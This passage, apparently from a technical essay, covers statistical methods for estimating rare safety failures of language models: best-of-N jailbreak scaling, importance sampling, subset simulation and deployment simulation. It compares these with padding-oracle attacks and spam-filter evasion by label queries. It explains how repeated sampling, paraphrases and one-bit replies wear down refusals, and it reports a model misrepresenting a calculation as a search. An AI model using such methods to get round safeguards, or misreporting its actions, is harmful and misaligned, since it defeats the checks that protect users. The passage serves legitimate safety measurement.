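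Kaur also compares a clean result with a single observed failure, and finds that for 520 prompts the clean result is the stronger evidence once the higher candidate rate exceeds 1.3 in 1,000. This is less striking at high rates, because a single failure then also favours the lower rate. If the candidates are 1% and 0.5%, for example, a tester expects five failures at the higher rate and fewer than three at the lower.

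Tests that better distinguish safe models from unsafe ones add more evidence than longer lists of prompts do. Kaur imagines an attack campaign that breaks an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If one such campaign fails, it provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts at the 0.1% rate. If the campaign breaks safe and unsafe models equally often, its failure provides no evidence. These percentages are illustrative. To measure real ones, an auditor would need to try the campaign on models already known to be safe or unsafe.

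### From the test to deployment

Suppose a service answers a million queries a day and fails on one in a million. It fails once a day on average, and the chance of at least one failure on a given day is 63%. A tester who wanted a 95% chance of seeing this failure before release would need about three million queries. If m test queries produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/m. To support the claim that a deployment of n queries will produce at most one failure on average, that limit must be no higher than 1/n, so the test must be about three times as large as the deployment.

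A typical safety test is much smaller than that. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put the usual test set at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A system that passes 2,995 tests without a failure could still fail a thousand times a day if it handles a million queries a day. This figure assumes that users send the kind of inputs the tester sampled, and it could be higher if some failures are rare in tests but common in use.

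### Why a rate costs more than a detection

A tester who wants to estimate the failure rate p, and not just whether it is above zero, needs to see many failures. The number of failures in m tests has a mean of mp and a standard deviation of about √(mp), so the relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(mp). An error of about 10% therefore requires around a hundred failures. At p = 0.001, that takes about 100,000 tests, roughly 33 times as many as are needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Halving the error takes four times as many tests.

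Comparing models also takes more tests than it might seem, because failures are rare. Suppose an old version fails at a rate of 0.1% and a new one at 0.05%. A tester needs about 47,000 tests of each version to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level.

### Repeated attempts on the same request

So far each test has used a new input. An adversary can also repeat the same request and get different replies, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. If a request has probability p of drawing a harmful reply, the probability that N independent attempts draw none is (1 − p)ᴺ. For a set of requests with different values of p, the expected share that have drawn no harmful reply after N attempts each is the average of (1 − p)ᴺ over the set.

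When requests have different failure rates p, the average of (1 − p)ᴺ across them can be much higher than (1 − p)ᴺ at the average rate. Suppose half the requests have a 10% chance of producing a failure on each attempt and half have a 0.01% chance, for an average of about 5%. If every request had a 5% chance, fewer than 1% would produce no failure in 100 attempts. In the mixed set, nearly all of the first half produce a failure but 99% of the second half don't, so about half the set produces no failure.

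Statisticians often describe a spread of probabilities with a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1). The number α controls how many requests have rates close to zero: the smaller it is, the more there are. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)ᴺ only replaces β with β + N, so the average has an exact form, in which Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial:

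share unbroken = Γ(α + β) Γ(β + N) / (Γ(β) Γ(α + β + N)) ≈ (Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)) · N^(−α)

The share of requests that survive N attempts falls as a power of N. By then, requests that break at a rate well above 1/N per attempt have mostly broken, those with rates well below 1/N have mostly survived, and the share with rates below 1/N is proportional to N^(−α). The figures below use α = 0.4 and β = 4, which give an average rate of 9%.

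| Attempts per request | Unbroken if rates vary | Unbroken if every request has the average rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 91% |
| 10 | 59% | 39% |
| 100 | 26% | 0.007% |
| 1,000 | 11% | practically none |
| 10,000 | 4% | practically none |

A test with one attempt per request cannot distinguish these two cases, since both columns start at 91%.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked both levels of this account on data from repeated jailbreak attempts, using 159 harmful requests and several commercial and open models. Survival fell exponentially on each request, while the average across requests followed a power law for most models. They also proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of per-attempt success rates p behaves like p^(b−1) near zero, so a Beta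 distribution is sufficient but not necessary. Llama 3 8B, the exception, supports the explanation because it had no cluster of requests with near-zero rates. It broke on every request within the budget, and its share of unbroken requests fell faster than any power law.

A tester can use the law to predict the result of a large attack from a small one. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 100 attempts on each of 159 requests and fitted α and β to the counts of successes. They then predicted the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts by multiplying the unbroken share at 100 attempts by (100/N)^α. Over twelve combinations of attack, model and judge, the predicted share broken after 1,000 attempts was off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which uses each request's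 observed success rate p to calculate its chance of staying unbroken as (1 − p)ᴺ, was off by 12.04 points. It treats every request with no success in 100 attempts as unbreakable, which is the mistake the rule of three prevents.

This forecast needs only yes-or-no results, so an outsider can make it. It also shows why a single-attempt score is a poor basis for ranking. Against GPT-4.1 mini, one attack method did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. Under Feng and colleagues' formula, a small α means that risk grows slowly with attempts and that there is a long tail of resistant requests, although one passage in their paper describes a small α as a sign of fast growth.

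### One reply against 10,000

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made the largest direct measurement of this effect in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They sent 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreaks, to five open-weight models trained to refuse. For each model and request, they recorded one greedy reply, in which the model always takes the most probable next token, and then drew 10,000 replies at random. A separate model trained as a judge scored each reply from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

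| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B look identical when judged on one greedy reply, but differ by ten points after 10,000 samples. Taking only a few samples can mislead in the same way. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that estimated failure rates started near zero and settled only after each prompt was repeated a moderate number of times.

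With so many samples, the judge's mistakes matter. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would, by the detection formula, flag 63% of requests even if the model never failed. Olmo's 17.9% eases this concern somewhat, because if the error rate were the same for all requests and models, it could not be much above 1 in 50,000. But the error rate may differ between models, so the highest percentages are probably more reliable as a ranking than as exact figures. The models are also small and had no separate classifiers in front of them, so the table describes trained refusal on its own.

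Small changes in wording changed the harm rates as much as anything else did. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 non-adversarial paraphrases each for 309 of the requests. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated harm rate was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase. A low rate for one phrasing is therefore weak evidence that the same request will have a low rate when phrased differently.

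### Importance sampling

Drawing 10,000 replies to each request is slow, and with plain sampling nearly all of them are harmless. Importance sampling draws replies from a different distribution, in which failures are common, and then reweights the results to correct for the difference.

The bank's payment filter wrongly allows 100 of a million equally likely amounts (50,000 to 50,099). A tester who suspects trouble near the limit draws half the amounts from the thousand between 50,000 and 50,999 and the other half from the full range. About 5% of the draws are then failures, compared with 0.01% under plain sampling. To correct for this, the tester weights each failure by the probability of that amount under the original distribution divided by its probability under the new one. The weight is about 0.002 for amounts in that thousand, and multiplying it by 5% gives the true failure rate of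 1 in 10,000. With 1,000 draws, the estimate has a relative error of about 14%. Plain sampling would need about 527,000 draws to be as precise.

In general, for an original distribution P and a new distribution Q, the estimate from k draws is

(1/k) × the sum, over the draws that failed, of P(x)/Q(x)

The estimate is correct on average for any Q that can produce every failure P can. A bad Q makes the estimate erratic, though still unbiased. If the faulty amounts lay outside the tester's window, the draws would rarely hit one, and each hit would have a weight of 2, a thousand times the weight of a hit inside the window. Most runs would then give an estimated failure rate of zero.

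The bank's tester needed only yes-or-no replies because the randomness was in the inputs, whose probabilities the tester knew. Angell and colleagues fixed the request and estimated how often the model's random reply was harmful, so P(x) is the model's probability of writing reply x. For Q they used a version of the same model altered to give harmful replies more often, partly blended with the original to keep the weights moderate. They chose the alteration by testing many settings on a tenth of the requests.

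Angell and colleagues report that these estimates matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples were enough for probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires the model's weights to build the altered version, and the likelihood of every reply under both versions to correct for the alteration. An outside tester who sees only whether a request was blocked or allowed has neither. Brute force can check the estimates only down to a point, since 10,000 samples without a failure show only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues left out requests for which brute force found no failures, and some of their estimates, down to a few in a trillion, are far below any rate that brute force confirmed.

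### Subset simulation

A tester without access to the model's internals can sometimes approach a rare failure in stages. Subset simulation, which engineers developed to estimate small failure probabilities in structures, writes one small probability as a product of larger ones. If a reply of 20,000 tokens is too rare to sample, the tester can find the length that a tenth of replies exceed, then the length that a tenth of those exceed, and so on. Writing F₁, F₂, … for these nested events and F for the target,

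P(F) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(F given the last level)

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied this to language models in a system called RARETRAP. RARETRAP starts with 1,000 random prompts and scores the severity of each reply. It keeps the 100 prompts with the most severe replies and makes small random changes to them, accepting a change only if the new reply meets the current severity threshold. After 900 new evaluations, it has 1,000 prompts whose replies meet the threshold, and it repeats the process. Each completed stage multiplies the estimate by 0.1.

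They studied two kinds of failure, overlong replies and degenerate repetition, both of which waste computing power. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, the length threshold rose from 492 tokens to 1,022, then 2,243, and finally the target of 6,000. After 3,700 evaluations, they estimated that 2.3 in 10,000 replies would reach the target. The same number of plain samples would contain fewer than one such reply on average. In four configurations where plain sampling was also feasible, the method's average estimate over five runs fell within plain sampling's 95% interval. They do not claim that the method is accurate for events much rarer than those.

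The paper's headline figure of as few as 200 evaluations comes from plain sampling, not from this procedure. RARETRAP first draws 200 plain samples and stops if at least 20 are failures. That happened in 16 of the 40 tests on open-weight models, all with estimated failure rates of 10% or more. The rarer failures, which the method is meant to find, took between 1,900 and 3,700 evaluations.

The rates also come from an artificial set of prompts. RARETRAP uses a second language model to turn random numbers into 40-token strings, which lets it make small changes and track probabilities. The strings do not resemble ordinary messages, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of them for Sonnet. Replacing the second model changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the figures as a common measure for comparing models, not as failure rates users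 would encounter.

Subset simulation needs no weights or likelihoods, but it does need a graded severity score. Suppose the score can only be 0 for "blocked" or 1 for "allowed", and allowed replies are failures. The only events a threshold can define are "score at least 0", which includes every prompt, and "score at least 1", which is the failure itself. There is nothing in between to serve as a stage, so the product shrinks to

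P(F) = 1 × P(F)

and the tester has to estimate P(F) by plain sampling. Until the first failure appears, all prompts tie at 0 and none is a better starting point than another. A program that ignored the ties would do worse than plain sampling, because it would multiply the estimate by 0.1 for a stage that every prompt had passed, making the failure look ten times rarer each time. Eshra and colleagues acknowledge that ties can bias their estimates. Even a graded score helps only if prompts close to a fairly severe one tend to be severe too. A failure that one exact phrase sets off, with no warning in its neighbours, defeats the method just as a binary score does.

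### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Jones and colleagues use the queries that came closest to causing a failure in a small test to forecast failures in a much larger deployment. For each query they measure an elicitation probability, the chance that a random reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Even a query with a probability of one in a million can help the forecast, because the highest probabilities often grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases.

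To make a forecast, they convert each probability p to a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small values. They take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of how rare it is. Extending the line gives the score ψ(n) expected of the worst query in n, and

p(n) = exp(−e^(−ψ(n)))

turns it back into a probability. For example, suppose the level that 1 query in 100 exceeds is one in a million, and the level that 1 in 1,000 exceeds is one in 10,000. Each tenfold increase in queries then multiplies −ln p by two thirds. The line predicts a worst-query probability of 0.2% among 10,000 queries, 1.7% among 100,000 and 6.5% among a million, even though no query in the test was likely to fail once in thousands of tries.

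The main experiments tested forecasts of whether Claude models would reveal information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 test queries to predict behavior in deployments up to about 1,000 times larger. When forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all forecasts of the worst query, 72% were that close, but the average error was a factor of 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so the remaining errors must have been large. About a third of these forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

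Fitting the line requires a number for each query. For most experiments, Jones and colleagues used the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, which they computed from token probabilities that many interfaces hide. A tester who gets only yes-or-no replies can instead repeat each query often enough to estimate its failure rate. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they drew 100 or 500 replies per query, and their predictions of whether the worst query would fail more than half the time were correct 75% of the time. But this works only when several queries fail at least occasionally. If every reply is "blocked", every estimated rate is zero and ψ is minus infinity, so the tester can't fit a line.

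Importance sampling can supply better inputs for such a forecast when the tester has the weights. Angell and colleagues estimated harm rates for 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases and used those rates to predict how likely the rest were to include a query above a given risk. The predictions matched well. In both studies, the small set and the large one came from the same source, and neither study tested what happens when users change their behaviour or adversaries adapt to the replies. Extending a line through ten points also can't reveal a separate cause of failure that none of the ten shares.

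### Replaying real conversations

The methods above estimate a failure rate for whatever inputs the tester supplies. OpenAI has tried to make those inputs match real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the company's method, called deployment simulation. The company takes recent conversations from users who allow it, removes identifying details, cuts each conversation off after a user's message, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to deceiving the user about tools. After release, the company grades real traffic in the same way, so it can check each forecast.

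OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. Its predicted rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors around ten times larger. The biggest miss for GPT-5.4 was the model using a browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real software, which more sampling would not have fixed. Overall, the method did not beat the simplest forecast, that each rate will stay where it was for the previous model. It did better where rates changed by at least half, predicting the direction of the change in 12 of 13 comparable cases, against 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

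None of the four models produced extremist content in response to that set of prompts. This result was uninformative, since the rate in real traffic rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies, fell to 0.8 and then rose to 4.6. Replaying ordinary conversations detected the direction of all three changes.

But the method is still plain sampling, so rarer failures require larger samples, in the proportion the formulas predict. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Noticing a new kind of misbehaviour requires a larger sample than measuring a known one. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they wanted 95% confidence of noticing all of as many as ten new kinds. With a sample of about 700,000, the lowest rate that met this standard was 1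 in 35,000, at which a behaviour appears 20 times on average. The rule of three would give a limit of 1 in 233,000 for the same sample, but only for a failure the graders already knew to look for and would recognise the first time.

Outside auditors can run a weaker version of this test by replaying public conversations. When OpenAI replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. An auditor who found no failures of a given kind in the same number of replays could support an upper limit of 3 in 100,000 on their rate in similar conversations. Replaying more conversations would lower the limit, but slowly. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays.

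## Cryptographic systems broken by one-bit answers

Finding rare failures by sampling takes many queries because nearly every reply is the same and none helps the tester choose the next query. In cryptography, one-bit replies sometimes do help with that choice. Some servers, called padding oracles, reveal whether an encrypted message decrypts to something in the right format, no matter who sends it. Bleichenbacher's 1998 paper, *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS*, showed that an attacker who collects enough of these replies can read a secret message without the key.

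### Why a format check leaks

RSA, which web servers long used to exchange secret keys, encrypts numbers. The public key consists of a large number n and an exponent e. To encrypt a number m, the sender computes mᵉ and keeps the remainder after dividing by n. n may be 1,024 or 2,048 bits long, and most messages are much shorter, so the sender pads them before encrypting them. In the format Bleichenbacher attacked, the padded block starts with the bytes 00 and 02, followed by at least eight random nonzero bytes, a zero byte, and the message. After decrypting the block, the receiver checks its format, and many servers returned an error if the check failed.

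The error leaks information because every valid block starts with the same two bytes. Read as a number, a valid block is at least 2B and less than 3B, where B = 2^(8(k−2)) and k is the length of n in bytes. Anyone can also multiply an encrypted number without decrypting it, since mᵉ × sᵉ = (ms)ᵉ. An attacker who intercepts an encrypted message can therefore pick a multiplier s, send the server the encrypted message multiplied by sᵉ, and learn whether the remainder of s × m divided by n falls in that range.

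Suppose n is 1,000 and a number is valid if it lies between 200 and 299. The attacker has intercepted a valid message, so there are 100 candidates for the secret. Multiplying the secret by 5 gives a number between 1,000 and 1,495, whose remainder after division by n is valid only if the secret lies between 240 and 259. The server replies "valid", which leaves 20 candidates. The attacker then multiplies the original message by 9, and the result is valid only if the secret lies between 245 and 255. A second "valid" leaves 11 candidates, while "invalid" would have left nine, in two separate groups. Averaged over both possible answers, the second query gives 0.99 bits of information and the first only 0.72, because the second splits the candidates almost evenly.

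### Why a million queries and not a thousand

With a real key, the first queries are far less informative than in this example. A random multiple of the secret starts with 00 02 about once in 65,536 (2¹⁶) tries, so by the entropy formula each reply carries about 0.00027 bit on average. A "valid" reply carries 16 bits, and an "invalid" reply carries 0.00002.

Later queries reveal more because the attacker no longer has to pick multipliers blindly. Once a single range is left, the attacker can calculate a multiplier that would make about half the remaining candidates start with 00 02. Yes and no are then about equally likely, so the reply reveals up to one bit, more than 3,000 times as much as an early reply.

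Bleichenbacher's estimate of the number of queries has one term for each phase:

3/P + 16k/Q

P is the chance that a random number passes the whole format check, and Q is the chance that a number starting with 00 02 passes the rest of it. For a 1,024-bit key, k is 128. Bleichenbacher used a cautious Q of 0.18, which makes P about 1 in 364,000. The three blind searches take about 1.09 million queries, and narrowing the range to a single number takes only about 11,400. The total is roughly 2²⁰, which is why this became known as the million-message attack. In Bleichenbacher's tests, it took between 300,000 and 2 million queries.

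Manger's 2001 paper, *A Chosen Ciphertext Attack on RSA Optimal Asymmetric Encryption Padding (OAEP)*, described an attack that needed only about 1,100 queries for a key of the same length. OAEP was the standard's remedy for Bleichenbacher's attack. It scrambles the message so that it looks random, but the first byte of the block is still always zero. If an implementation reveals whether a decrypted number is small enough to start with that zero byte, the attacker can ask questions from the start that are about equally likely to be answered yes or no. For example, if a secret is known to be below 100, asking whether its double is below 100 reveals whether the secret is below 50.

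| | Bleichenbacher | Manger |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a random number gets the rarer answer | 1 in 364,000 | 1 in 128 to 1 in 256 |
| Queries spent searching | about 1,090,000 | about 100 |
| Queries spent narrowing the range | about 11,400 | about 1,000 |

Both attacks use one-bit replies against keys of the same length. Manger's total of a little over log₂ n queries is close to the counting bound, because a block with a zero first byte has 1,016 unknown bits and each reply reveals at most one. The bound is only a guide here, since the public key and the encrypted message already determine the secret, and someone with unlimited computing power would need no queries.

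Real attackers can also replace queries with computation. García Escartín (2026), in *A Bleichenbacher bit-by-bit oracle attack from partial message knowledge*, considers an attacker who knows the last three bytes of the padded block. That attacker can try about 65,000 multipliers offline and pick one whose product with the block will start with 00 02 only if the next unknown bit is 0. If the server reveals whether the first two bytes are right, a single query reveals the bit. If it reveals only whether the whole format is right, each bit takes about four to six queries at first, and one query once the attacker knows about 100 bits. Without the three bytes, the attacker has to query the server to find a first valid multiple, which brings back the phase that takes many queries.

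### One byte at a time

*Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (Vaudenay, 2002) described a similar leak in CBC, a common way of encrypting long messages in blocks with a shared secret key. The receiver decrypts each block and then combines it, bit by bit, with the previous block of ciphertext. An attacker who changes a byte in that previous block therefore changes the matching byte of the decrypted text in a predictable way, even without knowing its original value.

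The padding here is one byte with the value 1, or two bytes with the value 2, and so on. The attacker varies one byte until the server accepts the padding, which usually means the decrypted block now ends in 1. The attacker can then work out the original byte from the change they made. There are 256 values to try, so each byte takes about 128 queries on average, and an eight-byte block takes about 1,024.

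Each query tests only one value, so the search is slower than one that halves the possibilities each time, which would need only eight queries per byte. The attack is still practical because the attacker can find each byte separately. Guessing all eight bytes at once would involve 2⁶⁴ possibilities.

TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, limited the damage by ending the session after a padding error. Vaudenay called such a server a bomb oracle because it stops answering after one wrong guess. An attacker therefore has a 1 in 256 chance of learning the last byte of a block and a 1 in 65,536 chance of learning the last two.

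### A stricter check leaks less

Bardou, Focardi and colleagues (*Efficient Padding Oracle Attacks on Cryptographic Hardware*, 2012) measured how much the number of queries depends on what a device accepts as valid. They also improved Bleichenbacher's attack by dividing the secret as well as multiplying it. If certain fractions of the secret are valid, the secret must be divisible by the denominator and lie in a smaller range. The attacker can then skip many multipliers that cannot succeed. The figures below are for 1,024-bit keys and an intercepted message that is already valid, which lets the attacker skip one of the three blind searches.

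| What the device accepts as valid | Original attack, mean | Original attack, median | Improved attack, mean | Improved attack, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct padding and the exact message length | too slow to measure | too slow to measure | 18,040,221 | 12,525,835 |
| Correct padding, any message length | 215,982 | 163,183 | 49,001 | 14,501 |
| The same, but zeros allowed in the first eight padding bytes | 159,334 | 111,984 | 39,649 | 11,276 |
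| Anything that starts with 00 02 | 38,625 | 22,641 | 9,374 | 3,768 |

The reply is one bit in every row, but the improved attack needs about 1,900 times as many queries against the strictest check as against the loosest. A strict check rejects many numbers that do start with 00 02, so the attacker gets the informative answer less often. The means are well above the medians because a few unlucky runs need many more queries. Half of the attacks finish within 14,501 queries, so an operator who relied on the mean of 49,001 would overestimate how many queries most attacks need.

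Longer keys do not help. Attacking an Estonian identity card with a 2,048-bit key took about 28,300 queries, fewer than the 49,000 for a 1,024-bit key, because a longer block is more likely to contain the zero byte that the format requires. The attack on the card still took longer, about 27 hours, because each decryption was slow.

Speed can matter as much as the number of queries. The RSA SecurID 800, a security token, had the loosest check, and the median attack on it took 13 minutes. Bardou and colleagues could not afford the hardware modules that banks use, but calculated that a module performing 1,000 decryptions a second would answer even 12 million queries in a little over three hours.

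### Three ways to close the leak

Bleichenbacher recommended encryption that is secure against chosen-ciphertext attacks. In the standard definition, an attacker submits two messages, receives the encryption of one, and may have any other ciphertext decrypted in full. The scheme is secure if the attacker cannot tell which message was encrypted with probability noticeably above one half. Bleichenbacher noted that people often regarded weakness against such attacks as only theoretical, because few real systems reveal full decryptions. The padding attacks showed that one bit of information about each decryption can be enough. A scheme that is secure when attackers see full decryptions is also secure when they learn only one bit about each.

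A security proof covers only the replies that its definition of security allows for. OAEP's proof did not cover implementations that let an attacker tell whether decryption failed because a number was too large or because the integrity check failed.

Authenticated encryption is the usual remedy when both sides share a key. The sender attaches a tag that only someone with the key can compute, and the receiver checks it before looking at the padding. Every altered ciphertext then fails at the same step, so the replies carry no information about the secret. This protection depends on checking the tag first, but Vaudenay pointed out that TLS added the padding after computing the tag, so the receiver had to remove the padding before it could check the tag.

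Black and Urtubia (2002), in *Side-Channel Attacks on Symmetric Encryption Schemes*, argued for authenticated encryption rather than better padding. Six of the eight padding schemes they examined lost their formal security once an attacker could learn whether the padding was valid. In one of the six, only an all-zero block is invalid. Recovering an unknown eight-byte block then takes about 2⁶³ guesses, which is impractical. But an attacker who suspects that the block contains a particular text can confirm it with a single query, so the scheme fails the formal definition of security even though an attacker could not feasibly read an arbitrary message.

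The easiest defense is to return identical error messages, but Manger explained that this is fragile because a misspelled word or an extra full stop is enough to distinguish two errors. System logs also often record the details that the public message leaves out. Timing can also reveal which error occurred. In OAEP, the attacker can supply a long extra input that some implementations process only after the first check succeeds. Manger suggested making this input ten megabytes long and timing the server with a wristwatch.

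### Why the patches kept failing

TLS kept the old padding for compatibility and added instructions for hiding whether the padding was valid. When the padding is wrong, the server substitutes a random secret and continues, so the connection fails later in the same way for valid and invalid padding. Each new version of the standard made these instructions longer.

Nineteen years after the original attack, Böck, Somorovsky and Young (2018), in *Return Of Bleichenbacher's Oracle Threat (ROBOT)*, scanned the web for servers that were still vulnerable and found them on 27 of the top 100 domains and about 2.8% of the top million. The rate was higher among large sites because many of them used equipment from one vendor, F5. Some servers always sent the same error message but sent it twice when the padding was wrong. Others either closed the connection or waited, depending on whether the padding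 was correct.

Facebook fixed its servers within a week of the report. Böck and colleagues then left out the last messages of the usual exchange and could again tell valid from invalid padding, so Facebook had to issue a second fix. The researchers blame the complexity of the instructions and vendors' failure to test for a well-known attack, which many common testing tools did not check for.

Timing leaks were even harder to eliminate. In February 2003, researchers published a version of Vaudenay's attack that relied on timing. The same month OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, began computing the integrity check even when the padding was wrong, so that messages with valid and invalid padding would take nearly the same time to process. A small difference remained, and researchers later exploited it.

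In *Everlasting ROBOT*, Kario (2023) tested five libraries for timing leaks in RSA decryption and found all five vulnerable. In one of them, decryption took about 155 microseconds, and the time differed by about 0.6 microseconds between valid and invalid padding. That was enough to decrypt a message on an ordinary laptop in about nine hours, with 163,000 queries. In OpenSSL and another library, the leak came from general-purpose arithmetic code that drops leading zeros, which makes small numbers slightly faster to process, so these libraries could leak even if the padding check itself was written correctly.

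Developers had often dismissed timing differences of a few hundred nanoseconds as too small to exploit. Red Hat's *The Marvin Attack*, a page on the same research, attributes this view to statistical tests that wrongly treated successive timings as independent. According to the page, a smaller difference only means that an attacker needs more measurements. The page lists fixes in dozens of products, including one for Java as late as April 2025, and marks several earlier fixes as ineffective. BearSSL and BoringSSL showed no detectable leak, so a safe implementation is possible.

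For software that cannot drop the old padding, Kario proposed returning a fake message whenever the padding is wrong. The software derives this message from the private key and the ciphertext, so the same input always gives the same output and the attacker cannot tell it from a real decryption. Kario recommends this only as a last resort because it is hard to implement correctly. TLS 1.3 removed RSA key exchange in 2018, and in July 2026 the body that sets internet standards also forbade it in TLS 1.2. Aviram (2026), in *Deprecating Obsolete Key Exchange Methods in TLS 1.2 and DTLS 1.2*, gives as one reason that variants of Bleichenbacher's attack appear every few years.

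### How far the comparison with AI safeguards goes

An AI safeguard that replies "blocked" or "allowed" also leaks one bit per query, so parts of this history apply to it. The number of queries an attack needs depends heavily on how often the attacker gets the rarer answer. An adversary whose every prompt is blocked is in much the same position as Bleichenbacher's attacker before the first "valid" reply. Partial knowledge can make later queries far more useful, as the three known bytes did.

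Information can also leak outside the official reply. A pause, an extra error code or an answer that stops halfway may reveal which safeguard acted, so making error messages less specific may not be enough to hide this.

But the attacks relied on an exact, published rule. A "valid" reply placed the secret in a known range with certainty, and the attacker could calculate which query to send next. No one, including the operator, can write down such a rule for a safeguard based on machine learning. There is also no known operation on prompts that changes a hidden quantity by a known factor, as multiplication does in RSA. One reply therefore gives only uncertain evidence about the next prompt, and repeating a prompt sometimes produces a different reply. Manger could derive the figure of about 1,100 queries from the key length, but researchers have to measure the number for a language model, and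 their result holds only for the attacks they tried.

The best defence, authenticated encryption, does not transfer to public chatbots either. It works because only honest senders have the key, so the receiver can reject all other messages without interpreting them, whereas a chatbot has to interpret messages from strangers. The chatbot could imitate Kario's fake messages by giving a plausible but false answer instead of a refusal, but it would also give false answers to people whose harmless requests it mistook for harmful ones.

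Cryptographers also agree on what counts as a successful attack. The attacker either recovers the message or does not, and the formal definition is even stricter. But jailbreak testers have to choose a threshold, and in tests by Cunningham and colleagues, the stricter of two thresholds more than tripled the number of queries per successful attack.

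## Learning a classifier's errors and parameters from its labels

A tester of a learned classifier has no published rules like those padding-oracle attackers relied on, so they have to infer what they need from labels such as "spam" and "not spam". They have to infer far less to get one message past a spam filter than to rebuild the filter.

### The cheapest message that gets through

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, turned the spammer's problem into a mathematical one. The spammer has one message that the filter blocks and one that it allows, and can submit any other message to see its label. Some messages serve the spammer better than others, so each has a cost that measures its distance from the ideal sales pitch:

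cost(x) = a₁|x₁ − y₁| + a₂|x₂ − y₂| + …

Here x is the message, y is the ideal one, and each numbered entry is a feature, such as whether a certain word appears. The numbers a₁, a₂ and so on set how much changing each feature adds to a message's cost. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any message the filter allows. The spammer wants a message with that cost, or at most k times that cost.

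Lowd and Meek ask whether a spammer can always find one with a polynomial number of queries, meaning a number that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of features and the length of the filter's description. The spammer does not have to learn the rest of the filter, and the question does not depend on any distribution of messages.

Their main results concern linear filters, which add up a weight for each feature and block the message if the total exceeds a threshold. Many spam filters of the time worked this way. If the features can take any numerical value, the spammer can get a message through with a total change within any chosen percentage of the smallest that would work. Changing one feature while holding the others fixed eventually flips the label, and repeated halving quickly finds the point where it flips. The distance to that point reveals the feature's relative weight.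 At 20 queries per feature, for example, a filter with 1,000 features would take about 20,000 queries.

Features with only two values are harder because the spammer cannot adjust them gradually. Suppose a filter gives 3 points for "prize", 2 for "free" and 2 for "offer", and blocks any message that scores above 4. The spammer's ideal message contains all three words and scores 7. If the spammer starts with none of them and adds "prize", the message scores 3, and adding either of the other words would raise the score to 5. The message is then missing two words, although removing only "prize" from the ideal message would have been enough. Lowd and Meek prove that, if all changes count equally, a polynomial number of queries is still enough to find a message that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

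That result holds even though working out the whole filter may be infeasible. Deciding whether a given word can ever affect the label is NP-complete, so nobody knows a fast general method for it. For example, if the word has a weight of one half and the other weights and the threshold are whole numbers, the word matters only when the other words' weights add up to exactly the threshold. An auditor looking for hidden behaviour might need to find that combination, though a spammer doesn't.

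This guarantee does not hold for filters of arbitrary shape. Lowd and Meek describe a filter that allows only two messages, one of which the spammer already has. If the spammer would prefer to send the other, they can find it only by a lucky guess or by trying exponentially many messages, as in Angluin's search for a single secret string.

### Labels near the decision boundary

A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which its label changes. For the bank's faulty payment filter, the boundary is a single amount, 50,100 dollars. For a classifier of images made of d numbers, it is a surface with d − 1 dimensions. Far from the boundary, a tester can usually predict an input's label from the labels of nearby inputs, so the classifier's reply gives almost no information. The reply can give nearly a full bit close to the boundary, where both labels can be about equally likely.

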